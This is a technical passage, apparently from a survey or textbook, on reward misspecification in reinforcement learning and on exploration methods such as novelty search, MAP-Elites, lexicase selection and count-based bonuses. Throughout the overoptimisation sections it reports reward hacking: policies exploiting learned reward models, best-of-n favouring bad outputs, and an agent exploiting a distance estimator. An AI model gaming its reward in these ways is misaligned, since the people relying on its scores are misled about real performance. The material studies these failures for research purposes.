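The loss for the pair is −log P if the annotator chose clip 1 and −log(1 − P) if the annotator chose clip 2. Training lowers the total loss over all pairs. With R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, P is 73%, so the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose clip 1 and 1.31 if the annotator chose clip 2.

Comparisons don't provide enough information to fully determine a reward. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The formula also depends only on the difference between R₁ and R₂, so adding a constant to every step's reward changes no prediction about clips of equal length. But the constant can change the best policy if episodes end. Suppose a model learned the coffee robot's distance penalty correctly but added 3 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting at the wall would be worth 10 and walking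 round it only about 2.9. Ibarz and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the ends of episodes from the agent, so that each game became one continuous run.

### Accurate predictions, wrong behaviour

A reward model can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still give the wrong policy the highest reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They mixed random actions at different rates into a good policy trained on the true reward, producing runs of varying quality. They labelled pairs of runs by true reward, fitted a reward model to the labels, and trained a new policy on it for a million steps. Then they checked whether the learned reward scored the new policy or the original one higher.

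| Task and number of comparisons | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Learned reward, new policy / good policy | Success, new policy / good policy | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target, 52,326 | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% | specification |
| Feeding a patient, 52,326 | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | 60% / 99% | specification |
| Scratching an itch, 52,326 | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% | specification |
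| Running (HalfCheetah), 780 | 97.1% | 1,608 / 1,101 | 40% / 86% | specification |
| Running (HalfCheetah), 52,326 | 99.7% | 191 / 816 | 33% / 86% | search |

The last column gives the results of the perfect-optimiser test. In the first four rows, the learned reward scores the new policy above the good one, so the good policy cannot be the best one under that reward. In the last row, the learned reward ranks the policies correctly, but the learner failed to find the better one. Tien and colleagues attribute this failure to the reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning to fix it.

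The feeding robot shows how a feature that merely correlates with success gets into the reward. Almost every run in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front. On that approach, the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions change together, so the comparisons could not show which one mattered. The model learned the signed difference, so the reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

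In the reaching task, states with fast-moving joints happened to have slightly higher true rewards in the data. The model gave speed a small positive weight, and the robot folded its arm and spun. A small weight does little harm at ordinary speeds, but the spinning produced speeds far beyond those in the data.

More accurate reward models did not reliably produce better policies. When Tien and colleagues added labelling noise, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced worse policies than models with 98.5%. Missing information did more damage. Without measurements of where the food was, the reward model for the feeding task produced a policy that succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when it had them. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without those measurements, so they were needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

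Human annotators also introduce errors. In Pong and Breakout, a specification failure arose because the annotators for Ibarz and colleagues favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In games that are hard to explore, annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, which produced "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. These pits may be places where the learned reward misleads the agent locally even though its optimum is correct, as with the coffee robot, or places where the learned reward is actually highest. Telling which would require scoring a successful game with the same reward model.

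### When the policy leaves the data

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour similar to its training data, but training a policy against it changes how the policy behaves. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True acceptability | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
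| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

If we draw pairs of different outputs at random, this reward ranks 92% of them correctly, because most pairs are A against B. *Best-of-n* sampling draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. With four draws, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.84, since A usually beats B. With 20 draws it falls back to 0.73, and with 100 it is 0.47, because the draws then almost certainly include C. The learned reward of the chosen output rises throughout. A perfect optimiser would always choose C, so the reward was misspecified from the start, even though a little optimisation improved the results.

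Ibarz and colleagues found the same reversal in Atari. They took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where predicted reward climbed steeply while the game score collapsed.

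### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern, which they call *overoptimisation*, in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

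They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new policy and the starting one. This is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so 1,000 samples give about 5.9. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

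reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly that gain deteriorates. Both can vary with the proxy's size and training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples. The whole gain disappears at d = 5, but reaching that would take around 200 billion samples, so best-of-n becomes impractical long before it undoes its gains. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Its formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and the gain is gone once d reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak.

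Larger proxies had smaller values of β. More data generally helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

One question in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten samples, a small proxy chose "A sponge". Given 100, it chose an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Given 30,000, it chose one about a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so it is evidently a proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

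Random error alone would not produce the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, each extra point of proxy reward brings on average

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. With equal variances, half of each gain is real, and the true reward never goes down. The decline needs errors that favour particular behaviour, as the feeding robot's did. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point with a proxy that is always wrong by a fixed amount. It ranks every output correctly, so best-of-n can do no systematic harm.

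The pattern also extends to training methods that learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found a limit that depends on the number of comparisons. If σ is the spread in true quality among responses, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

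σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

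Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, the square-root-log curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. A plain logarithm did almost as well for the smallest proxy, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. By this formula, 500 times more data allows only about 6 more units of divergence before further optimisation stops increasing the true reward.

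With current reward designs, reinforcement learning still raises the reward after performance on the task has started to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on scores for how well they met lists of written criteria. On medical questions from outside the training set, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In both cases the later policy was worse but earned a higher reward, so these are specification failures.

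### Scoring each step of an answer

Most reward models for language models score only the finished answer, which makes the reward sparse. A *process reward model* scores every step of the reasoning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces large-scale process reward models to a project in which people labelled each step of many solutions. To save that labour, later teams had a language model complete the solution many times from a given step, and labelled the step with the share of completions that reached the correct answer.

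Yang and colleagues report that these automatic labels are often worse than human ones. This is likely because the labels measure how well the current model does after a step, not whether the step is correct. A mistake therefore scores well if the model usually recovers from it, and a correct step scores badly if it leads to a proof that the model cannot yet finish. The second error is a misleading slope, like the first moves of the coffee robot's detour, and can cause a search failure even if the final answer still determines which solution earns the most reward.

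How the trainer adds up the step scores determines whether they also change the best answer. If every good step earns a positive reward, padding an answer with extra steps raises the total, much as step rewards led the iPhone agent to stall. Only the first and last scores count if the trainer instead rewards the change in score from one step to the next, which is potential-based shaping without discounting.

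An approach that requires fewer resources applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, objects that such a model has learned only from complete answers, so its scores for fragments are unreliable. Zhang instead divides the complete answer's score among its parts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that credits each part with its average contribution. Computing these shares still involves scoring incomplete text, but they add up to the complete answer's score, apart from a fixed starting value. Errors in scoring fragments can therefore mislead the search but cannot change which answer scores highest, though the method does not correct errors in scoring complete answers.

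These problems concern the quality of the step scores. They do not show how far true performance falls when a model is heavily optimised for those scores. The overoptimisation curves measure that fall for whole answers.

### Robots judged by vision-language models

In robotics, a vision-language model can score a robot's attempt at a task from a video and the instruction. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot trains on such scores. The robot had to open the middle drawer of several. One reward came from Robometer, a recent vision-language reward model, and another from the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. The team then ran the trained policies on a physical robot.

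| Training reward | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Right drawer, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer scores a successful attempt higher than one that opens the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would miss this problem. The usual accuracy check would also miss it, because it compares random successes with random failures, and most failures are attempts that achieve very little. On that check, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time.

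Luo and colleagues explain the result with a known formula. If training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀, the best policy gives each attempt τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

With a large β, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all the attempts it can replace. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for the right drawer, 0.61 for the wrong one, and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes therefore became more common, replacing attempts that did little, just as moderate optimisation would favour both A and C over B in the three-output example.

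A stacking task shows a clearer specification failure. In one arrangement, Robometer gave stacks of the wrong cube an average score of 0.67 and stacks of the right cube 0.55. Training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. The drawer task is less clear because attempts on the right drawer score slightly higher on average, but a perfect optimiser seeks the highest-scoring attempts rather than the highest average. In a restricted version of the task, strong optimisation made wrong-drawer attempts dominant while success fell, so Robometer's top-ranked attempts were wrong there too.

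*RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges of robot attempts and found, more encouragingly, that models that scored attempts more accurately also produced better robot policies. The results of Luo and colleagues are compatible with this, since success rose in their tests too. But when they used RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter model as the reward, wrong-drawer openings rose by 11.6 points and successes by only 5.9. Benchmark accuracy predicts part of the effect of training, but engineers also need to know which failures the reward model scores highly.

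*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same attempt. *VLAW* (2026) found that its judge labeled too many failed attempts as successes, and reduced these errors by accepting a "yes" only when its probability exceeded 0.8. A threshold like this helps if bad attempts get lower scores than good ones, but in some of the drawer tests, Robometer's success detector marked 89% of wrong-drawer attempts as successful and only 73% of correct ones.

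An engineer can also apply the formula before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any harmful outcome scores above the attempts it could replace. This check predicted the direction correctly in all nine of the main studies by Luo and colleagues, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. Their repair, shown in the last row of the table, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place before rendering the images that Robometer scores, so opening the wrong drawer earns nothing. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair requires a simulator during training and only works for errors the engineer already knows how to describe.

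### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The most common general defence is the KL penalty, which reduces the policy's reward as it moves away from its starting point. In the three-output example, a penalty weight β of 0.02 leaves A with 90% of the probability and gives an average acceptability of 0.85. A weight of 0.005 gives C 69% and brings the average down to 0.55. The penalty can work well, but the engineer has to find the right weight without seeing true acceptability.

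Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did no more than stopping early would have. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer openings, which rose with divergence at every checkpoint. Tien and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty on distance from the reward model's training data, but none improved performance. They suspect that the agent learned to exploit the network that estimated the distance.

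Another defence is to train several reward models and give a high reward only where they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues in support of this approach, although Eisenstein's team concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Models that learn from the same data can share a mistake. If no run in the data ever passed behind the patient's head, every model could learn the signed difference, and they would all agree. Ibarz and colleagues used disagreement between models to choose which clips to label, and found it no better than choosing at random.

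Fresh labels address the source of the problem because they cover the behaviour the policy has just learned. When Ibarz and colleagues kept collecting labels during training, annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common, and persistent reward hacking appeared only in the runs with frozen reward models. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should rise by βd log k. At the distance where a single reward model would peak, the peak score is βd, so four rounds would add about 1.4 times that score. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

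Tien and colleagues got a worse result from fresh labels. Over 50 rounds, they sampled ten new runs from the latest policy, labelled them by the true reward, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's accuracy stayed high, but the policy's success rate stayed low. New labels can expose a mistake, but the reward model may be unable to learn the distinction needed to correct it. Their itch-scratching task suggests this explanation, since more data and larger reward models did not produce a policy that could scratch, while giving the reward model a direct signal for "scratched" improved performance drastically.

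## Searching for new behaviour instead of reward

Fresh labels and corrected images change the reward. When the reward's best policy is already the right one, as with the coffee robot at a discount factor of 0.9, the engineer can keep the reward and change the search. One family of methods ignores the reward during the search and looks for behaviour that differs from everything tried so far.

### Scoring behaviour by how unusual it is

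Lehman and Stanley first described *novelty search* in 2008 and set it out in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It breeds policies as a genetic algorithm does, but selects them by how much their behaviour differs from that of other policies, instead of by a fitness measure such as closeness to the goal.

The engineer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that sums up a whole episode, whereas exploration bonuses reward an agent for individual states. For a robot in a maze, the description can be the coordinates of the place where it ended up. The novelty of a behaviour x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ:

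ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, which permanently stores every behaviour whose novelty was above a threshold when it first appeared.

On the coffee grid, suppose the archive holds four final cells, (0,0), (1,0), (2,0) and (2,1), and k is 3. For simplicity, we ignore the rest of the population and measure distance in columns plus rows. A robot that stops against the wall at (2,0) has neighbours at distances 0, 1 and 1, so its novelty is 0.67. A robot that stops in the top row at (2,2) has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, so its novelty is 2. Novelty search therefore breeds from the robot in the top row, even though the robot at the wall is closer to the machine.

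Once (2,2) is in the archive, another robot that stops there scores only 1, while a robot that reaches (3,2) scores 2. The search therefore continues along the top row, even though the score does not take the machine into account. The goal is used only to decide when to stop, which still requires checking whether each robot has reached it.

When the reward is misspecified, the result of novelty search depends on the test used to choose a policy. At a discount factor of 0.5, the coffee robot earned more reward by waiting at the wall than by fetching coffee. Novelty search could still find policies that send the robot round the wall, and an engineer who stops at the first one to reach the machine gets coffee, whereas choosing the policy with the most reward would give a robot that waits at the wall.

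### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two simulated mazes. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the rough direction of the goal. The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, the search had to explore areas with much lower fitness to find a way through. They used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them. They ran it 40 times per maze with each of three kinds of selection. Each run lasted up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one trial of one network.

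| Selection | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, mean evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved | Hard maze, mean evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| By final distance to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| At random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, choosing robots by their distance to the goal worked no better than choosing them at random. (A later passage of the paper gives four successes for distance instead of three.)

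In the second task, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Early policies all fell over, so selection by distance favoured the ones that fell the farthest, and falling farther may not lead to walking. For novelty search, the behaviour description was the position of the robot's centre of mass at each second. A new way of falling scored as highly as a step, but once the search had tried the easy ways to fall, a robot had to stay on its feet to do anything new.

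Over 50 runs of each method, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average and those selected by distance travelled 2.88. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best one selected by distance travelled 6.8. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a repeating stride. Novelty search had more information, since distance selection used only the start and end positions. Lehman and Stanley answer that adding the positions in between to the fitness score would have favoured a particular style of walking.

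Novelty search does not reward refining a solution after finding it. Lehman and Stanley suggest improving its results afterwards with an ordinary objective, or rewarding novelty and fitness together.

### A humanoid in a three-sided trap

Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried rewarding both. They started from *evolution strategies* (ES), a method that improves a policy by testing small random changes to it. Let θ be the list of the network's parameters. Each generation, ES makes n copies θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. Every copy plays a full episode and earns a total reward fᵢ. The parameters then move towards the changes that scored well, with a step size α:

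θ ← θ + (α/nσ) × (f₁ε₁ + f₂ε₂ + … + fₙεₙ)

The three new methods keep this rule but weight each random change differently. Nᵢ is the novelty of copy i. Conti and colleagues convert rewards and novelties to ranks so that neither dominates the other.

| Method | Weight on εᵢ |
|---|---|
| ES | fᵢ |
| NS-ES | Nᵢ |
| NSR-ES | (fᵢ + Nᵢ)/2 |
| NSRA-ES | wfᵢ + (1 − w)Nᵢ |

In NSRA-ES, w starts at 1, so at first the method follows reward alone. It lowers w by 0.05 whenever 50 generations pass without a new best reward, and raises w by 0.05 when a new best appears. (The pseudocode in the supplement to *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* has the two weights the wrong way round.)

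The new methods also train several policies, five in the humanoid tests, that share an archive. Each generation, the algorithm picks one policy to update, with a probability proportional to that policy's novelty. At the end it returns the policy that earned the highest reward, so even NS-ES uses the reward to choose its final policy.

In the trap task, a simulated humanoid earns reward for the distance it travels forward, and a small three-sided enclosure stands just ahead of it. Going round the enclosure earns far more than walking into it, so staying inside is a search failure. Conti and colleagues described behaviour by the humanoid's final position and ran each method 10 times. They also ran an ordinary walking task with no enclosure, where the humanoid could go in any direction and was also rewarded for staying upright, saving energy and avoiding hard impacts. The table gives the median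 score of the best policies. The two tasks have different rewards, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sided trap | 5.3 | 16.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| Ordinary walking | 8,098.5 | 6,010.5 | 6,756.9 | 7,923.1 |

Agents trained with ES walked into the trap and got stuck in every run. NS-ES agents avoided it but made slow progress, since a new position to the side is as novel as one ahead. NSR-ES, which used both reward and novelty from the start, did better. NSRA-ES agents first walked into the trap, like the ES agents, then escaped as the weight on novelty grew, and finished with the highest score.

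On the ordinary task, ES beat both NS-ES and NSR-ES. The small gap between ES and NSRA-ES was not statistically significant. NS-ES learned to walk without following the reward, which is impressive, although walking helps a humanoid that has to keep reaching new positions.

Conti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of novelty from the effect of training five policies at once. Some of those policies got stuck in the trap, which made the area less novel and pushed the others to explore around it.

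### Novelty in Atari games

Conti and colleagues also ran the four methods on 12 Atari games, five times each. The behaviour description was the console's memory at every step of the episode, 128 numbers at a time, although the policy itself saw only the screen. In preliminary tests, ES had settled too early on a poor strategy in five of the games. Their median scores were:

| Game | ES | NS-ES | NSR-ES | NSRA-ES |
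|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 871.7 | 805.5 | 876.9 | 906.4 |
| Freeway | 31.1 | 22.8 | 32.3 | 32.9 |
| Frostbite | 367.4 | 250.0 | 2,978.6 | 3,785.4 |
| Q*bert | 1,075.0 | 1,234.1 | 1,400.0 | 1,350.0 |
| Seaquest | 960.0 | 1,044.5 | 2,329.7 | 960.0 |

Novelty alone (NS-ES) did worse than plain ES in three of these five games, even though ES was stuck in all of them. Combining novelty and reward in equal parts (NSR-ES) beat ES in all five. In six of the other seven games, NS-ES and NSR-ES both scored below ES. In the seventh, Montezuma's Revenge, all four methods scored zero. NSRA-ES scored higher than ES in eight of the 12 games.

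In Seaquest, ES learned to take its submarine to the bottom, shoot fish and never come up for air. Surfacing gives up points for a while but allows a much longer game. NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, though it scored little more than ES because it was not trained to hit anything. NSR-ES learned both to surface and to shoot.

Like ES, NSRA-ES stayed at the bottom because its weight, w, changed too slowly. Since w can fall by only 0.05 every 50 generations, it can drop only from 1 to 0.8 in 200 generations. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did about as well as NSR-ES. The adaptive method avoids unnecessary exploration, but someone has to decide how long a plateau should last before it counts as a trap.

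Better exploration also does not make up for a weak learner. In Beam Rider, the best of the four methods scored 906. Noisy DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by adding noise to its network, scored 20,793 after about a tenth as many game frames.

### Keeping the best policy of each kind

NSR-ES and NSRA-ES are simple examples of *quality diversity*, a family of methods for finding a collection of policies that behave differently and each perform well. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible behaviour descriptions into bins, each of which can hold one policy. The algorithm repeatedly picks a stored policy, changes it slightly and runs it, then stores the new policy if its bin is empty or if it scores higher than the policy already there (*DEI*, 2026).

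If each final cell on the coffee grid has its own bin, a robot that stops at (2,2) competes only with other robots that stop there. It stays in the archive even if it does much worse than the robot at the wall, and a later change to it may produce a robot that reaches (3,2). Go-Explore's archive keeps promising places for a similar reason.

*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) compared quality diversity with methods that pursue fitness alone, running each method 20 times. Scores in the maze tasks depend on the final distance to the goal, with a maximum of 0. In a small maze for a wheeled robot, a plain genetic algorithm had a median score of −12.1, while MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, reached 0. In a larger maze for a legged robot, the genetic algorithm and TD3, a standard reinforcement learning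 algorithm, both finished near −15.8. A version of MAP-Elites that also uses gradients from TD3 reached −3.8.

MAP-Elites did far worse in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used the same maze simulator and also described behaviour by final position. Over six tasks with 10 runs each, MAP-Elites found a path to the goal in 0% to 30% of runs, and ordinary novelty search did so in 10% to 80%. The two teams used different software and settings, which evidently affect the results a great deal. The reward is unlikely to explain the difference. When bins are final positions and the score is distance to the goal, policies in the same bin have nearly the same score, so the reward hardly affects which ones survive.

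Liu and colleagues' own method searches two related mazes at once. It copies useful policies between the searches and pushes them towards different regions of the space of possible networks. It succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs, compared with 40% to 90% when it only copied policies. The method requires a second, related task.

### How much the behaviour description gives away

An engineer who describes a maze robot by its final position has already built into the search the assumption that location matters. Quality-diversity algorithms usually depend on this kind of human guidance. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) notes that expert users set the descriptions in MAP-Elites.

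Coiffard and colleagues tested how the choice of behaviour description affects MAP-Elites, using the same wheeled robot in a maze each time. MAP-Elites solved the maze within 200,000 evaluations when the description was the robot's final position, but needed about 900,000 when it was the average readings from the robot's distance sensors. It failed when the description was the share of time that each bumper touched a wall.

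Lehman and Stanley tried fitness itself as the behaviour description, so a robot scored well for ending at an unusual distance from the goal. This solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. On the coffee grid, (2,0) at the wall and (4,2) on the far side are both two steps from the machine, so a trapped robot and a nearly successful one would get the same description.

A neural network can learn the description instead. The AURORA method trains one to compress each episode's record into a few numbers, which it uses as the description. In Coiffard and colleagues' wheeled-robot maze, AURORA reached the goal but took 1.5 times as many evaluations as MAP-Elites using final position as the description. An extended version took three times as many there, but in the legged robot's maze it scored −3.2 with help from gradients, about as well as the hand-picked description. Learned descriptions therefore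 reduce the need for an expert but take more computing.

A second objection is that there may be too many new behaviours to search. Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search differs from trying everything because a vast number of networks lead the robot to the same place, and the walls limit how many places it can reach. To end up somewhere new, a robot has to get better at navigating. They tested this by removing two walls from the hard maze, so the robot could wander into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and selection by distance in 2.

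A longer description of the robot's behaviour did not cause the same trouble as the open maze. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per episode, which gives 400 numbers, novelty search solved the enclosed maze without significant slowdown. It also worked with a very coarse description that distinguished only 16 final positions, though it took about three times as many evaluations. The open maze was hard because the robot could keep doing new things without learning anything about the maze.

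MAP-Elites works less well with long descriptions, because each added value multiplies the number of bins. With 30 recorded positions and ten bins per coordinate, there would be 10⁶⁰ bins, nearly all for journeys that no robot could make. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the bins with a score, calculated as a policy's mean distance to its nearest neighbours among fitter policies. A policy can then survive by performing better or by differing from those that do. In maze tests with increasingly long descriptions, this method produced a better and more varied collection of policies than MAP-Elites every time, although the tests did not measure how often a robot reached a goal.

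### Splitting the reward into parts

Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, solved deceptive problems without measuring novelty or keeping a set of diverse policies to breed from. They divided the reward into parts and chose parents by *lexicase selection*. For each parent, the algorithm shuffles the parts. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first part, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate is left or the parts run out. A policy that is best at one part can therefore become a parent whenever that part comes first, however low its total reward. When scores are continuous, ties are rare and the first part usually determines the choice alone. *DALex* (2024) describes a looser variant for such cases, called epsilon-lexicase.

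Suppose the coffee robot earns a point for each step closer to the machine and loses a point for each step away. We can split its reward into the points it earns in the three left-hand columns and the points it earns in the two right-hand ones. A robot that stops at the wall earns 2 on the left and 0 on the right. A robot that goes up and over to (3,2) earns 0 on the left and 1 on the right. The second robot's total is lower, but lexicase selection between the two picks it half the time.

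However, lexicase selection does not preserve every useful step. A robot that stops at (2,2) earns 0 on both sides, so it always loses to the robot at the wall. Dividing the grid differently would not help, because both of its extra moves lower its reward. Novelty search would keep this robot, whereas lexicase selection needs a single random change large enough to take a robot from the wall to (3,2).

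Boldi and colleagues ran each method 10 times on a deceptive maze, dividing the reward into parts, one for progress in each region. The versions that used the divided reward reached the goal faster than MAP-Elites, while selection on the undivided reward did not reach it. In a second task, a chess knight had to visit all 64 squares of a board exactly once. With the board divided into 16 or 64 parts, lexicase selection found longer tours than MAP-Elites. They did not include novelty search in the comparison.

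Dividing a reward by region again assumes that location matters, but dividing it by time, for example into quarters of an episode, worked about as well in the deceptive maze. When the aim was to reach as many different places as possible while using little energy, dividing by time worked less well for exploration, and Boldi and colleagues conclude that MAP-Elites generally explores better on such tasks.

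The parts add up to the original reward, so if that reward ranks the wrong policy highest, dividing it does not correct the ranking. The method also needs a reward that arrives in many pieces. If the coffee robot earned a single point for reaching the machine, every part would be zero until some robot had reached it.

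## Exploration bonuses and why they stall

An exploration bonus, the extra reward for new or surprising states, gives a robot something to follow even if it has never reached the machine. Because the bonus arrives step by step, almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. The algorithm maximises the return from

r = r_task + β × r_bonus

where r_task is the reward the designer supplied and β is the weight of the bonus.

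### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on N, the number of times the agent has visited a state, and is usually proportional to 1/√N. The error in an estimate from N observations shrinks at about this rate, so the bonus is largest for the states the agent knows least about.

Suppose the coffee robot keeps its distance penalty but also earns a bonus of 3/√N when it enters a cell for the Nth time. It has waited at the wall 100 times and has never been beyond it, so the reward for waiting is now −2 + 0.3 = −1.7. On its first trip round the wall, the rewards for the six moves are 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, all higher than for waiting. By the hundredth trip, each bonus has fallen to 0.3, and the robot's rewards are close to the original ones again. With a discount factor of 0.9, it keeps fetching coffee because that was already the best policy under the original reward, but with a discount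 factor of 0.5, it goes back to the wall once the bonus has become small.

Counting works on a grid but not in a video game, where the same screen hardly ever appears twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that gives each screen a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If the model were keeping a tally, with N̂ sightings of this screen out of n̂ in total, the two would be

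ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

A screen seen twice in ten steps has ρ = 0.2 and ρ′ = 3/11, and the formula returns 2, which matches the actual count. Pseudo-counts have an advantage over ordinary counts for screens the agent has never seen. If a new screen resembles familiar ones, the model already assigns it a fair probability, so its pseudo-count is above zero and its bonus is smaller than a count of zero would give.

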